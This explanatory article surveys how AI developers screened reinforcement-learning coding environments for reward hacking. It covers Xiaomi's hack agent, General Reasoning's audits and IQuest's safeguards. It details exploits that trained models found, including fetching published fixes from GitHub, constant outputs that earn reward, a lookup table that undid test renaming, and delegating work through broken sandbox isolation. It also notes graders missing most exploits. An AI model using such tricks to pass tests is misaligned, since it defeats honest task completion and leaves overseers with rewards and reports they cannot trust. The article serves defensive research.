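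Even under a fixed recipe, the timing forecast was less exact than the forecast of which exploit would come first. In the six runs where Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, exploitation began after 62 to 73 percent of the predicted number of steps. The exploits spread faster and earned rewards sooner than in the main runs.

Small training runs can therefore complement exposure by helping a designer choose a recipe that delays any exploits that remain after repair. SimHack could in principle also rank exploits, because it allows any number of behaviour categories and each known exploit could have its own. Deng and colleagues used a single category for all exploits, so their results don't show whether SimHack can predict which of several will become dominant.

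## Developers' reports: screening before training and what training still found

The controlled experiments rely on repeated training runs, which developers of large models can rarely afford. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a language model with about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million on a smaller version. In runs this large, developers also use many safeguards at once, so it is hard to tell what each one contributed.

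### Xiaomi's hack agent

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi searched for exploits before its final run. About two thirds of the training tasks involve coding. In early experiments on repairing software projects, the model repeatedly passed the tests by finding the fix that the project's developers had published. When asked to repair a fault in the testing tool pytest, for example, it installed a newer version of pytest and read the corrected code. In other runs it downloaded source code from GitHub or looked up the history of the bug report.

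Rajan's method of running the patch beside a reference fix wouldn't expose this exploit, because the agent may have copied the reference fix itself. The correctness check also has to cover how the agent obtained its answer.

Xiaomi first cleaned the environments by deleting build logs, leftover patches and cached files that might reveal the answer, removing every version of the project later than the task's starting point, and restricting network access. It then had a "hack agent" attack the cleaned environments. The agent received examples of exploits from the early experiments, tried them and looked for new ones. It found many exploits that the cleaning had missed and that Xiaomi had never seen in training. Xiaomi made repairs and reran the agent, repeatedly finding more weaknesses, until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

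Xiaomi charts the share of environments that the agent could exploit in each round and reports that it ended at zero. However, this share measures progress against only one attacker. In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, a stronger model still broke a reward function after a weaker one had run out of exploits.

An attacker trained on known exploits can still miss unfamiliar ones. EleutherAI fine-tuned two models on some kinds of coding exploit and tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both models found only about 35 percent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5 percent. A hack agent can therefore also report exploits that a policy not told to cheat would seldom use. Xiaomi's repeated attacks may well have found more than 35 percent of exploits, but Xiaomi doesn't estimate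 how many its agent missed.

### What the 2 percent figure measures

During the final run, confirmed exploitation stayed below 2 percent of trajectories for both models. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each, or 25,088 trajectories, so 2 percent would be about 500 per step. Effective screening could explain the low share, but so could other safeguards.

Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained the model on examples of the model's own cheating, corrected so that it recognises the mistake and returns to the task. Xiaomi also told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions. Both measures could make the model less likely to cheat even if the environment still had exploits.

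Xiaomi also changed the reward for many coding tasks. A language-model grader examined all the attempts at a task together, and when it confirmed that an attempt had used a leaked or external answer, Xiaomi set that attempt's reward to zero. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass honestly and two pass with a copied fix. Without the correction, the average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, and each copied fix has an advantage of 0.625. With the correction, the average is 0.25 and each copied fix has an advantage of −0.25, so training makes copying less likely instead of more likely.

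This correction alone might have kept exploitation below 2 percent. Measuring the hack agent's contribution would require training the same model with the same grader on environments the agent had not screened, and Xiaomi reports no such run.

The figure also excludes exploits that the grader missed. Bercovich and colleagues tested a monitor without access to the agent's reasoning, and it caught 44 percent of exploits. If the grader caught the same proportion, a confirmed share of 2 percent would mean a true share of about 4.5 percent. Because a confirmed exploit gets no reward, training also favours exploits that the grader misses, which is the danger that Deng and colleagues warn about.

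Some undesirable ways of passing tests may not count as exploits under Xiaomi's rule about leaked answers. Xiaomi compared two smaller coding runs, one with the grader and one without. The policies trained without it increasingly relaxed validation, suppressed error messages and changed settings specifically for the evaluation, none of which requires a leaked answer. This comparison is the closest Xiaomi comes to a controlled test of its safeguards, but it didn't vary the screening.

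Checking for exploits during training is also expensive. Grading accounted for 12.7 percent of the larger model's reinforcement learning cost, or about $330,000, although this included judging the quality of honest solutions.

### What Avalon's training exposed

*Avalon-M1* describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in groups of up to nine agents. The company audited its environments before training but describes the training run as the real test. Every one to three days, it searched 10,000 to 100,000 recorded sessions for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for large clusters of identical scores, which often mean that agents are giving a constant answer. It also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what had earned the reward.

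The 305 fixes that the company merged during the run included repairs for faults other than reward exploits. Crashes, time limits and similar failures affected 49 environments, and 34 had grading errors or broken tasks. In one public collection, 982 tasks lacked the solution programs they needed. Such faults can mislead training even without cheating, because an agent that does the task correctly may receive zero reward.

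Also, not every fix is for something the first audit missed. General Reasoning trained in 147 environments but added many of the public ones during the run, as other organisations released them.

The company sorts the exploits by how they work. For each kind, the table adds a search that could plausibly have exposed it before training. An environment can appear in several rows, so the counts can't be added together.

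| Kind of fault | Example | Environments | Possible search before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference leakage | feedback names the hidden tests | 60 | submit a wrong answer and read the feedback |
| recoverable solutions | the fix remains in the project's history | 14 | try a list of known hiding places |
| constant-answer floors | the same answer every time earns much of the reward | 16 | submit constant and empty answers |
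| reward design | more tool calls earn more reward | 11 | run agents that do nothing or repeat one action |
| delegation | a program passes its work to an existing tool | 15 | ask a capable agent to avoid writing the program |
| lookup tables | a program stores the expected outputs | 2 | ask a capable agent to defeat the grader |

### Faults that a simple search would have found

The first four kinds mostly need little skill from the attacker. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. Printing "error" for every program earned 28.74 points, about three quarters of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. A designer could have found this exploit by submitting one trivial program.

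In another environment, the task was to name the starting chemicals needed to make a given product, and answers were graded by their similarity to the correct chemicals. Submitting the product itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. A search can find this exploit just by copying the product from the question into the answer.

General Reasoning now recommends checking that constant, empty and do-nothing answers score close to zero. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on another large coding model, describes a similar test used when building tasks. The reference solution must pass, and a solution that does nothing must fail.

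### Faults that needed a capable attacker

Delegation and lookup tables take more work to find. In one environment, agents had to write Redis, a database server, in Rust. One submission was a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. The grader should have run it in isolation, but the isolation tool didn't work in that environment, and the grader silently continued without it. The sandbox also still contained a Python interpreter. A designer could have found the broken isolation with a short test, but finding the complete exploit required an agent that could write a working server in Python.

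An agent learned to defeat a defence in the C-compiler environment. Agents had to write a compiler, and they could see the test programs and use gcc, an existing compiler that the environment needed for other steps. In case an agent stored the expected outputs, the designers also graded each submission on copies of the tests with different variable names and spacing.

The agent ran gcc on the original tests and stored the outputs in a table. Before looking up an output, its program removed the spacing and replaced every name with a placeholder, which undid the designers' changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest submission. General Reasoning then added changes such as redundant parentheses and rewritten constants, and the table missed 98.6 percent of the programs. The company regards generating new test programs for every submission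 as the complete fix.

These cases don't show that only a trained policy could have found the exploits. General Reasoning says its model is not at the frontier, so a stronger model could have attacked the environments before training, and there were large differences between attackers in the audits of coding tasks. The company concludes that "The policy is the most thorough auditor", but it compares the policy with code review, not with a hack agent like Xiaomi's.

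Training provided far more attempts than most searches would. The run lasted 200 steps, with at least 200 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task, for a total of at least 640,000 attempts. That is about 4,350 per environment if they were spread evenly. An exploit with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 4,350 attempts, but only a 1 percent chance in ten attempts. Reinforcement can then make it common enough for an audit to detect.

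### Repairs that moved the exploit

Some exploits became visible only after General Reasoning had blocked an easier one. In OpenSWE, a public set of software-repair tasks, agents could at first find the fix in the project's version history. After the company removed that history, one audit found that agents fetched the project or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

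A search that stopped after the first repair would have missed this second route. Lyu and colleagues saw the same kind of switch in their small experiments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists evidence that models may cheat more severely when they can't use an easier path. Xiaomi's repeated rounds address this problem if the hack agent searches the repaired environment as persistently as the original.

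Blocking the network entirely would have stopped these downloads, but some tasks need network access to install software. General Reasoning therefore filtered requests by site, path and type, and tightened the rules before the agent's first command. Allowing a trusted software library wasn't always safe. For projects written in Go, the standard download service also supplies later versions of the project, which may contain the fix.

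For tasks in which an agent writes a program from scratch, General Reasoning moved from blocking individual exploits to checking a property of every submission. Its Rust build rejects code marked "unsafe", which could bypass the later checks, and then rejects any program that imports the functions for starting other programs. This blocks the Redis exploit regardless of which second program the submission tries to start or what that program does, so nobody has to find each variant first. Like a sound analysis, such a strict check can reject honest work. The company had to fix blocked submissions or hidden results in 23 environments.

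### Comparing the developers' figures

Xiaomi reports the share of trajectories in which it confirmed exploitation, while General Reasoning reports how many environments needed each kind of fix, including fixes for leaks that agents may never have used. A single faulty environment could produce thousands of exploiting trajectories or none. The 60 environments with reference leakage therefore can't show that General Reasoning's screening was worse than Xiaomi's.

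IQuest Research also cleans its environments, blocks suspicious commands during runs, and excludes trajectories with confirmed cheating from training. It does not report an exploitation rate, so it is unclear how well these safeguards work. All three companies are reporting on their own systems, using detectors and definitions they chose, and none compares training on screened environments with training on unscreened ones.

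Xiaomi released some of its training tasks to the public, and General Reasoning's use of them in its own run is the only outside check on Xiaomi's environments. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks (19 percent), General Reasoning found the solution on the main branch of the project's version history, where an agent could read it. Xiaomi had said it removed later versions from every task, and it had instructed its hack agent to look for leaked solutions.

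Neither company says whether the hack agent had cleared these same tasks in the same form. The agent may have missed the solutions, or Xiaomi may have accidentally restored them when packaging the tasks for release. A designer can guard against the second possibility by running the final search on the exact files that training will use.
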